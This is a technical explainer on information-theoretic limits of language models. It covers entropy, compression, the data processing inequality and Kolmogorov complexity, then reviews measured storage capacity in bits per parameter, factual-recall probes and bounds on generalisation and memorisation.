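# Information-theoretic limits on what trained models can learn and know

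## What does it mean to measure knowledge in bits?

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities and how much space the message needs. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) founded it as a theory of communication over noisy channels. The same mathematics covers trained models, because training carries information from data into a file of numbers, and using the model carries some of that information into an answer. Each step has an upper limit on how much information can get through. Some of these limits are theorems that hold for any possible model, while others were measured on particular systems and might shift with a better design.

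Most of the models discussed here are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. A model's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and large models have billions of them. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce an answer.

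### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Nobody can say exactly how much information a page of Wikipedia contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem by generating biographies of invented people, so they knew in advance how much information the biographies contained. Their program picks each person's birth date uniformly at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 possible dates.

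A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. A yes-or-no question that halves a list of equally likely dates therefore yields one bit. Sixteen such questions can single out one date among 65,536. A birth date drawn from 67,200 equally likely dates carries slightly more information, log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.04 bits. This is the sum of about 3.6 bits for the month (12 options), 4.8 for the day (28 options) and 7.6 for the year (200 options).

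When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average matters. The entropy of a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x) is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)},$$

the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. For evenly drawn dates this gives 16.04 again. Suppose instead that a careless clerk entered the same default date for half the people in a register, and that the rest of the dates are spread evenly. The entropy falls to about 9 bits, because half the time there is very little to tell.

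Entropy also sets a lower limit on the average number of binary digits needed to record an outcome. If each outcome has its own string of digits, and no string is the beginning of another, the best code has an average length between H and H + 1. This is Shannon's coding theorem, as stated in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008). A single birth date needs 17 digits, since 16 digits distinguish only 65,536 cases. A thousand dates encoded together need 16,037 digits, or about 16.04 per date, because the total is rounded up only once.

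Mutual information is how many bits knowing one thing removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left in X once Y is known. Learning the year of birth removes 7.64 of the 16.04 bits. Learning the person's employer removes none, because the program of Allen-Zhu and Li draws employers independently of dates. It does, however, place everyone's working city at the employer's headquarters, so the employer removes all uncertainty about the city. The quantity is symmetric (X reveals as much about Y as Y about X) and never negative. That holds on average only. In the clerk's register, the news that one person's entry is not the default raises the uncertainty about that person's date from 9 bits to 16, even though such news is worth one bit on average.

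### Why predicting a text and compressing it are the same task

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for each correct guess and kept the characters the person had missed. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same places, could restore the whole passage from this version. A good predictor can therefore be used to compress text. From experiments like this, Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, compared with 4.76 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. This estimate is not very reliable because, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a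 Large Cognitive Experiment*, Shannon's value of 1.3 bits rested on a single subject.

The same language model can be used to encode and decode a text through arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the slice for the symbol that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way for the following symbol, and continues to the end. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person born on October 2, 1996 might treat 12 months, 28 days and 200 years as equally likely. The first step then keeps the stretch from 0.75 to 0.833 (the tenth of twelve months), the second keeps 1/28 of that, and the third keeps 1/200 of what remains. The final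 slice is 1/67,200 wide. Any number inside it identifies the date to a decoder that runs the same model, and writing such a number takes about 16 binary digits, plus one or two for rounding.

A wider slice needs fewer digits. If the model has learned the date and gives it a probability of 0.9, the cost drops to 0.15 bits. In general, the code length of a text is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and for a text of n tokens this is a sum over the tokens, where cₜ stands for all the text before token number t:

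$$L(x_1 \dots x_n) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_t \mid c_t).$$

Work on compressing text with current models, such as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), still starts from this sum. Apart from the choice of logarithm, the sum is also the loss that pretraining minimizes. Training a language model therefore means looking for a shorter code for its training text, whether or not anyone uses the code. Conversely, any compressor, even the file-compression program gzip, yields a predictor if we give each text a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits.

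The decoder needs the model, so the model's size matters too. Delétang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. When they included the model's own file, the total was 1,409% of the original size. A short code for one text can mean that the model has learned a pattern or that its weights store the text.

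### The data processing inequality

Trace a fact from the world to an answer:

$$\text{world } W \;\to\; \text{data } D \;\to\; \text{weights } \Theta \;\to\; \text{answer } A.$$

The arrows mean that each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Under that condition the data processing inequality holds, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source:

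$$I(W;A) \;\le\; I(W;\Theta) \;\le\; I(W;D).$$

To prove this, we can count the bits that the data and the weights together give about the world in two orders. Starting with the data, the total is I(W;D) plus whatever the weights add once the data are known. Starting with the weights, the same total is I(W;Θ) plus whatever the data add once the weights are known. The weights add nothing once the data are known, because the training algorithm had access to the world only through the data, and any randomness it used was independent of the world. The data may still add something once the weights are known, and that amount cannot be negative, so I(W;Θ) is at most I(W;D). The same argument, applied one step further along the chain, shows that the answer gives at most as many bits about the world as the weights do.

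Grünwald and Vitányi explain intuitively that processing can either rename the possibilities, which preserves the information, or merge some of them, which loses information. If every biography in the training text gives the month and year of birth but omits the day, the text carries at most log₂ 2,400 ≈ 11.2 bits about each birth date. No architecture or amount of training will recover the missing 4.8 bits, and a model that names a day will be right one time in 28.

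The theorem applies only if the arrows show every route from the world to the answer. If the model can call a search engine during inference, the search results are a second route, and D has to include them. People can also put information into the model through its design. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a network's architecture could encode a fixed data set without any trainable parameters, which is why their lower bound on storage concerns data drawn at random.

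A more important restriction is that the inequality measures information but ignores the work needed to extract it. For example, an encrypted register of birth dates, stored next to its key, already contains every date. Decrypting it adds no bits, but it lets a clerk look people up. Computation can therefore make data more useful without violating the inequality, and researchers have proposed a separate quantity, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn.

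### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source of messages, not of any one message. A source that can send only two messages has at most one bit of entropy, even if each message is an encyclopedia. This makes entropy hard to apply to a model that already exists. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) considers one trained model and one data set, and nobody can estimate an entropy from a single sample.

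The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a single string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. Ten thousand ones in a row have a tiny complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The first million digits of π also have a small complexity, although they look patternless. Most strings have no such short description. Fewer than one in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits, because there are too few short programs. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That constant can be much larger than the number of bits needed for a single birth date, so the measure is informative only for long strings. For a table of a million dates drawn uniformly at random, K is almost certainly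 close to 16 million bits. If a short program generated an equally random-looking table from a short starting number, K is at most the combined length of the program and the number.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one did. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K is at least a million bits. This second program consists of a fixed part (the K-calculator and the search loop) plus the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. If the fixed part is a few thousand bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, but by the definition of K, no program that short can print the string. If the fixed part is longer, a large enough number in place of one million gives the same contradiction, so the K-calculator cannot exist.

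K can still be bounded from above. Any real compressor produces a description of the string, and K is at most about the length of that description, though in general we can't know how much shorter the best description would be. Morris and colleagues use arithmetic coding as the compressor, so in practice their estimate of K is again minus the logarithm of a model's probability. This is reasonable because, for strings from a known and simply described source, the average Kolmogorov complexity is close to the entropy.

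### Stored facts, learned regularities and answers

None of these quantities measures meaning. Shannon called the semantic side of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and a false birth date takes up as many bits as a true one. A network trained on invented birth dates for real people may hold 16 bits per person about its data without holding any about the world. The word "knowledge" is also ambiguous, and three of its meanings require different measurements.

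Measuring knowledge in bits can mean measuring the facts a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). Each of their invented people has 47.6 bits of knowledge, not counting the name. The working city adds nothing because it is determined by the employer. To measure how much of this a model has stored, they add up its code length over the tokens that state the fact and ignore padding such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". A model that predicts the year correctly but has no information about the month and day needs 8.4 bits for the date instead of 16.04, so the other 7.6 bits count as stored. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), keeps both the biographies and the partial credit for dates.

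Knowledge can also mean learned regularities. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" followed by the 31 digits of the answer. A model may assign those digits a high probability because it stored them, or because it can multiply. They call the first memorisation, meaning information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern explains, and the second generalisation, meaning information about the process that produced the data. To separate the two, they count the bits the trained model saves on a text beyond what a reference model of the general pattern would save. For random strings, the reference is exact. For real text, it is a larger model trained on far more data, so the boundary between memorisation and generalisation depends partly on which larger model is chosen. The number of bits is also a poor measure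 of how useful a regularity is, since a short program for multiplication can solve any number of problems.

The last meaning of knowledge is the answers a system can give. Encoding a fact means storing it in the weights, and recall means producing it when someone asks in a new way. Either can occur almost entirely without the other. Allen-Zhu and Li report from earlier experiments that when each biography appeared in one fixed wording, models could memorise it word for word, but almost none of its facts could be extracted for other tasks. Conversely, a system with a search tool can correctly answer questions about people even when its weights store nothing about them.

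### Where a limit can bind

A register lists a million of these invented people, whose birth dates total 16 million bits, and a model is supposed to answer questions about them.

The data may contain too little information. If the text omits the day of the month, a network of any size can learn at most 11.2 million bits from it.

The weights may be too small to hold the information. A file of n bits can be in only 2ⁿ different states, so it cannot hold more than n bits about anything. A network with a million parameters of 8 bits each can therefore hold at most 8 million bits, roughly what the years of birth alone require, and measured capacities are well below that limit. Real models have even less room relative to their training data. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Even if all 32 bits of every parameter were used for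 storage, the model would have less than a fiftieth of a bit per token, so it has to discard most of the detail or replace it with regularities.

Finally, inference may use only part of the information in the weights. The model has to find the relevant information from the wording of a question, with limited computation and a limited context. The context is the text the model can use when it produces its next token, including text it has already written. Because of these limits, a model can fail to give a date that its weights store in full.

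## How many bits can a network's weights hold?

A network cannot hold more bits per parameter than are used to store each parameter. Developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits per parameter and often round the finished weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. In practice, networks hold far less than this limit because most of the digits in a weight have almost no effect on the network's answers.

The perceptron, a single-layer network from the early days of the field, is simple enough for an exact calculation. It multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Suppose it has to memorise a coin flip for each of m input points, so that each point carries one bit. The weights define a plane through the origin, and the perceptron gets every label right if all the yes points lie on one side. Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how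 many of the 2ᵐ possible labelings such a plane can produce, as long as the points have no special alignment:

$$C(m,n) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

With two weights, this gives all 4 labelings of two points, 6 of the 8 labelings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. When m = 2n, a perceptron can produce exactly half of the possible labelings, for any n. For large n, it can produce almost any labeling of slightly fewer than 2n points, but almost none once there are slightly more than 2n. It can therefore memorise about two random labels, or 2 bits, per weight. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit differently, by calculating what share of all weight settings fits a random set of labels and finding that it shrinks to zero at two labels per weight. Both calculations use real-number weights with unlimited digits, so the limit of 2 bits per weight holds even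 when file size sets no limit.

Current language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Morris and colleagues note that theoretical capacity estimates do not yet cover modern transformers with many layers, so the capacity figures for these models come from experiments.

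### Two bits per parameter from invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on their invented biographies. The networks had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the biographies covered 10,000 to 10 million people. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact, in any wording. Each attribute had 50 sentence templates, so a person's 1,000 exposures came in about 1,000 differently worded biographies.

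They took the bits that the trained network saves, compared with someone who has no information about these people, and divided them by the number of parameters P:

$$R = \frac{N\left[(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}})\right]}{P}.$$

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The two ℓ terms are the network's average code lengths, in bits, for a name and for a person's attributes when the network is given the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that, apart from small terms, any model with these code lengths needs at least as many bits of weights as the numerator. The ratio R, however, is measured on particular networks.

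After 1,000 exposures, the best networks of every size reached just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. If the data amounted to at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the network learned nearly all of it. After only 100 exposures, the best ratio was about 1. Long training required a lot of computation even at this scale. One run on data about 10 million people took 8.5 days on 64 Nvidia A100 processors.

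A register of a million people holds about 54.9 million bits, or 54.9 bits per person. The 47.6 bits for each person's attributes consist of a pronoun (1 bit), the birth date (16.04), a birth city from a list of 200 (7.64), a university from 300 (8.23), a major from 100 (6.64) and an employer from 263 (8.04). The other 7.3 bits come from learning which people exist. Singling out one of 160 million possible names takes 27.3 bits, but only 19.9 once the network has learned the list of a million names. The difference, log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits, is what the network has learned per name. At a safe 1.8 bits per parameter, the register needs a network of about 30 million parameters. With only 100 exposures, it needs about 55 million.

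An ideal code would store the same register in 6.9 megabytes, while the network's 30 million 16-bit parameters take up about 61 megabytes. The network is an inefficient way to store a table, but it can also read and write English sentences about the people listed in the table.

Most design choices had little effect on the figure of 2 bits. Deep and narrow networks did as well as shallow and wide ones. Replacing the templates with biographies written by another language model, or using one fixed wording per person, lowered the ratio only slightly. Even networks without any feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, although many researchers locate factual memory in those layers. Architecture mattered more when training was short. At 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, and the Llama and Mistral designs stored 1.3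 times less than GPT-2, a gap that Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a variant of the feed-forward layer that is harder to train. Architecture seems to affect mainly how quickly a network fills up. The later *Physics of Language Models* paper on architecture design therefore compares designs at 100 exposures.

### Rounding, experts and junk

Rounding the weights after training is called quantisation. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded 16-bit weights to 8 bits, capacity hardly changed, even in networks that were already full. After rounding, those networks held about a quarter of the information their file size allows. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, a loss of more than half. The 4-bit result depends on the rounding software, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that networks trained for 4-bit weights might keep more.

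A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation and reduces storage capacity modestly, because experts that are idle for one token still store facts used in processing others. In a test with 32 experts per layer, each token used 8.8% of the parameters, but capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, fell by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100.

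Junk data did much more damage. In these runs, one eighth of the training tokens described the people to be learned, with 100 exposures each. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared twice. The networks could learn almost nothing about the people in the pool, but capacity for the useful biographies still fell by a factor of 20, to roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. More exposures to the useful biographies restored most of the lost capacity, so the junk must have lowered it more by slowing learning than by filling the weights. The loss disappeared when the seven eighths instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people.

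Allen-Zhu and Li reduced this loss of capacity by putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web page might carry the domain name wikipedia.org. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The networks learned without further help to prioritize storing the text after this token.

These results qualify the paper's best-known prediction, that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The paper's figure for the knowledge in those texts is a rough estimate, and the largest network tested was one-fourteenth the size. Storing that much would also require training on each fact about 1,000 times, in text without much junk. That is realistic for the capital of the United States, which may appear 1,000 times in a single pass through Wikipedia, but not for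 most people's birth dates.

### About 3.6 bits from random strings

Morris and colleagues removed language from the problem altogether. They built strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries exactly 11 bits and a string 704. Since no string reveals anything about another, a network can save bits on a string only by having stored something about it. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the stored amount is

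$$\text{stored bits} = N S \log_2 V - L,$$

where L is the code length of the whole set under the trained network.

Each network was trained from scratch several times, on larger and larger sets of strings. It memorised small sets completely. Beyond a certain size, additional strings no longer raised the total number of bits it memorised, and the highest total over all set sizes is the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters in a 16-bit format memorised at most 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter, which is as much information as 35,650 complete strings contain. Across all the networks, which had between about 80,000 and 7 million parameters, the 16-bit figures ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, and a fitted line gave about 3.6.

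Repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights, which have 16 more binary digits each, raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This fits both the perceptron, whose capacity stays at 2 bits per weight even with unlimited digits, and the finding that rounding weights to 8 bits caused no loss. Using the last digits of a weight would require training to set them precisely and the rest of the network to turn tiny differences between weights into different predictions, but networks trained in the usual way do little of either.

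It is not surprising that this figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, because the training was far more repetitive. Each network trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step. With a set of 36,000 strings, each appeared about 57,000 times during training. With 8 million strings, each appeared only 256 times, and in one convergence test the network stored 1.98 million bits from a set of that size, compared with about 3.6 million from smaller sets. Morris and colleagues expected longer training to close this gap. They also describe their capacities as lower bounds, since training is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

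### Why the figures from 2026 disagree

Newer measurements have not produced a single constant. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, 2026) used random binary strings, some far more frequent than others. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) gave small transformers a random label to memorise for each pair of numbers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, 2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could recall every fact in a set of random triples with the same form as (Paris, capital of, France).

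*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies the random-string method to adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a model and train while the model's own weights stay fixed. Developers often publish the adapter on its own, so its capacity limits how much of their private training data it can reveal.

| Study | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
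|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 bits for each 100-digit string that the network predicts with 90% accuracy | about 0.5 (one layer) to 1 (12 layers) |
| Song and Ye | bits saved on the labels, compared with guessing evenly | 0.785 |
| Basareh and colleagues | the whole set, if the network recalls every fact | 0.72–1.80 (up to 780 facts); 2.04–2.19 (1,560 facts or more) |
| Tan and colleagues | bits saved on 704-bit strings, compared with guessing evenly | 2.0–3.4 (LoRA adapters); 3.95 (all weights of a small model) |

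Some of the spread comes from the length of training. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data their networks needed to get 99% of the random labels right, and found that the number depended mainly on f, the size of the data set as a fraction of the network's estimated capacity:

$$T \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}.$$

By this formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. The formula has no derivation and was fitted only to data sets that took up between 2% and 51% of capacity, but it suggests why a study that stops training early reports a low capacity. Tan and colleagues saw the same effect. Their readings were 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, and even at the end each doubling of training still added 2 to 7%. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the most common string appeared millions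 of times during the training of a 12-layer network while the rarest appeared about 40 times, and the loss was still falling when training ended.

The number of exposures a string needs is not constant either. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings halfway through training and found that the networks learned the new ones faster than the first set. Their largest one-layer network memorised some of the new strings after a single exposure. Since the strings had nothing in common, the network must have acquired a better way of memorising, which they call meta-memorization. A large pretrained model has had far more training, so the figure of 1,000 exposures may not apply to it.

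The definitions can also make the figures too high or too low. Counting 100 bits for every string above 90% accuracy overcounts strings just above the threshold. A network that is right nine times out of ten, with stated probabilities that match, saves only 0.53 bits per binary digit. The same rule counts nothing for a string that the network has half learned. Basareh and colleagues use a stricter rule, in which one wrong answer disqualifies the network, and they allowed up to 40,000 exposures to reach a perfect score.

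Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but this disagreement depends on which parameters are counted. A transformer has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. They gave each entity its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts, while the remaining weights grew much more slowly. A network of width 19, with only 4,617 parameters outside the table, was enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. The facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each parameter outside the table. That is far more than even 32-bit weights can hold, so most of the information must be in the table, which had about 316,000 parameters. Counting all the parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

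The low ratios for small fact sets have a similar explanation. With 45 facts, three quarters of the parameters lie outside the table and have little to store. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may have much more capacity than earlier studies estimated, but they acknowledge that they did not test models whose vocabulary stays fixed as the number of facts grows. Ordinary language models are of this kind, so the experiment does not support the conclusion for them. It does show that careful tuning matters, because the networks had to be much wider to memorise the same facts when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned.

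Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a transformer can memorise N facts with on the order of √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their theorem lets the precision of each parameter grow with N, so it is compatible with a constant limit on bits per parameter at fixed precision. By the file-size ceiling, a thousand parameters can hold a million one-bit facts only if each parameter has about a thousand binary digits. Trained networks already leave most of the digits in a 32-bit weight unused.

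The adapter results show that position matters as well as number. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those on attention layers 2.03. When Tan and colleagues put a larger adapter on an untrained network with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, which might suggest that an adapter needs the features of a pretrained model. The real obstacle was that the random network's output scores were too small to make any token much more likely than the others. One additional trainable number, which multiplied all the scores, raised the figure to 3.23. A measured capacity can therefore reflect a bottleneck that has little to do with storage. (How much of an adapter's capacity reinforcement learning uses depends on how much information its rewards supply.)

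Finally, these figures count each distinct fact once, but a network may store some facts twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks with 35 million parameters learned about 15,000 invented people from biographies and from question-and-answer pairs that stated the same facts. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the questions but lower on the biographies. Accuracy on the biographies rose when each format had its own set of tokens. The paper interprets these results as a sign that the two versions competed for limited capacity. If so, real training text, which repeats the same facts in many formats, may leave room for fewer distinct facts than the constants suggest.

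Differences in task, training length and definition of capacity could explain the range from 0.5 to almost 4 bits per parameter, but no study has varied them one at a time across all these set-ups. The best-supported figure for facts that a model has to retrieve by name is about 2 bits per parameter after very long training. This was measured on small transformers, and a better training method could raise it.

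### Does the relation hold in released models?

Nobody knows how many bits of fact a released model's training data contain, so Allen-Zhu and Li's calculation cannot be repeated on it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses an indirect test with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The answer to many is the founding year of a little-known institution, or a computer scientist's research field and one of that person's papers or systems. Reasoning helps little with such questions. Removing ambiguous questions left 1,311, and each model's score was its average accuracy over the seven tiers.

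Across 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li then used the line to estimate a model's size from its accuracy. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true size. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold each way, so an estimate of 100 billion parameters is compatible with a true size of about 31 to 320 billion.

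For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token (R-squared of 0.67 versus 0.41), which agrees well with the laboratory work. Li also tested whether factual recall had improved over time, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models match much larger old ones, and by one estimate capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If factual recall had kept pace, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 15 points a year. The measured rise was about 1.6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Better training recipes have apparently not let developers store many more obscure facts in the same number of weights.

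The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, Pine AI. Li sorted questions into tiers by which of six reference models, ordered by size, could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This favors questions on which larger models do better. Li also excluded some models from the fit because they refused too many questions or had lost accuracy in later training. The trend extends to dozens of models that weren't used to choose the questions, but the R-squared of 91% probably overstates how closely recall follows size in general.

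The test also doesn't measure bits per parameter. A founding year carries about 9 bits, so all 1,311 answers might total 12,000 bits, which 6,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. The estimates in the billions come entirely from the fitted line and the assumption that a model that can answer these questions has also stored many other similarly obscure facts.

More fundamentally, Li infers size from recall, and recall can change while the number of weights stays the same. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its accuracy by 17.3 points, which on the fitted line corresponds to a model 12 times larger. Refusals lower the estimate. Li's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which he attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. He therefore treats the estimates for models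 that often refuse as lower bounds. A model may also fail to recall a fact it has encoded, even when it does not refuse. The estimates are even less certain for the largest closed models, because only two open models above a trillion parameters were available to fit that end of the line. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 5.3 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.7 to 17.1 trillion, and OpenAI has not published a figure for comparison.

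## What can no learner get from a finite set of examples?

A network with plenty of spare capacity can still fail to learn a fact, because its training examples may not determine that fact. How much it can't learn for this reason depends on how many possibilities the examples rule out, and we can count those possibilities if the problem is small enough.

### One label, at most one bit

Suppose a network reads ten yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. A function can answer each case either way, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. Denker and Wittner (1987) pictured a huge number of copies of such a network, each with different weights, and treated training as discarding every copy that gets an example wrong.

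On average, a label rules out at most half of the remaining functions. If half of them output yes on a case and half output no, the label removes exactly half. If 90% output yes, and each function is equally likely to be the right one, there is a 90% chance that the label removes 10% of them and a 10% chance that it removes 90%, for an average of 18%. Picking one function out of 2ᵇ takes b bits, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so a learner needs at least b labels to be sure of the right function.

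A network that can produce all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions therefore needs all 1,024 cases. After 1,023 of them, two functions remain, and they differ on the last case. If the network can produce only 2⁵⁰ functions, about 50 informative labels can single out one of them, which then determines the outputs for the other 974 cases. Those outputs are sure to be right only if the true function is among the 2⁵⁰. Denker and Wittner concluded that a designer should make a network no more general than the task requires.

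Current networks do not follow this advice. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that algorithms that classify photographs well can also fit more than 90% of randomly assigned labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They generalize anyway because training favors some functions over others. With this preference, the number of bits a learner needs is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the right function before seeing any examples. This number can be small even if the network could have produced 2¹⁰²⁴ other functions.

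Some facts, however, cannot be inferred from other examples, whichever functions the learner prefers. In the register of a million invented people, each birth date is independent of the others, so a learner that has read 999,999 entries can only guess the last person's birth date.

### How far the training error can mislead

Developers judge a model by its errors on new examples, the test error, but training lowers the error on the examples it uses. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a limit on the average gap between the two:

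$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{test error} - \text{training error}]\,\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

Here S is the training sample, n is the number of independent examples in it, and W is the trained weights. I(S;W) is the mutual information between the sample and the weights, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). σ limits how widely the loss on one example can vary. For a loss between a and b, σ is (b − a)/2, so it equals 1/2 when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. The average is over all the samples the learner might have received.

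If the weights were independent of the sample, the training error would be as fair a measure as the error on any other n examples. The gap arises because training uses information about the sample to select weights that suit it. For a classifier trained on 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 5.9 percentage points if the weights carry 100 bits of information about the sample, and at most 18.6 points if they carry 1,000 bits. At 10,000 bits, or one per example, the limit is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful in a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets half the answers right.

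For large networks, the limit is usually larger than any possible gap. The only easy upper bound on I(S;W) is the amount of information the weights can hold. A network with 25 million parameters that stored 2 bits in each would have 50 bits for each of a million training images. The formula would then allow a gap of 416 percentage points, though no gap can exceed 100. The weights may hold far less information about the sample than their capacity allows, but measuring the true amount would require knowing how the weights vary across all possible samples, and a developer has only one.

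*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) replaces the information about the whole sample with the information about each single example. The difference can be large. If the labels are coin flips, weights that record only whether the number of yes labels is even carry one bit about the sample but none about any single label. Both versions are still in use, for instance in *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026). Both guarantee a small gap when little information is stored, but neither implies that a model is poor because it stores a lot. A nearest-neighbor classifier keeps its entire training set, gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example, and can be quite accurate.

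### When accuracy requires memorisation

Feldman went further and showed that the most accurate learner may have to memorise. A collection of bird photographs contains many kinds of picture (a species, seen from some angle, in some light), and most kinds are rare. In a sample of n pictures, some kinds will appear exactly once. Such a kind may make up about 1/n of all future pictures, in which case memorising its label improves accuracy, or it may never appear again. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise the labels in both cases to be as accurate as possible.

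Feldman counts a label as memorised if the trained model gets it right but would probably have got it wrong without that example in the training data. To show how much accuracy a learner can lose by not memorising, he considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item in ten classes. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. The best possible learner fits all the labels and gets about 15% of new examples wrong. A learner that fails to fit the one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

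The worse learner has the smaller gap between training and test error. It guesses at the one-off examples and gets nine tenths of them wrong, so its training error is about 15% and its test error about 22%. The better learner has a training error of 0% and a test error of 15%. Limiting the information in the weights, as one might do based on Xu and Raginsky's bound, can therefore shrink the gap but cause more mistakes.

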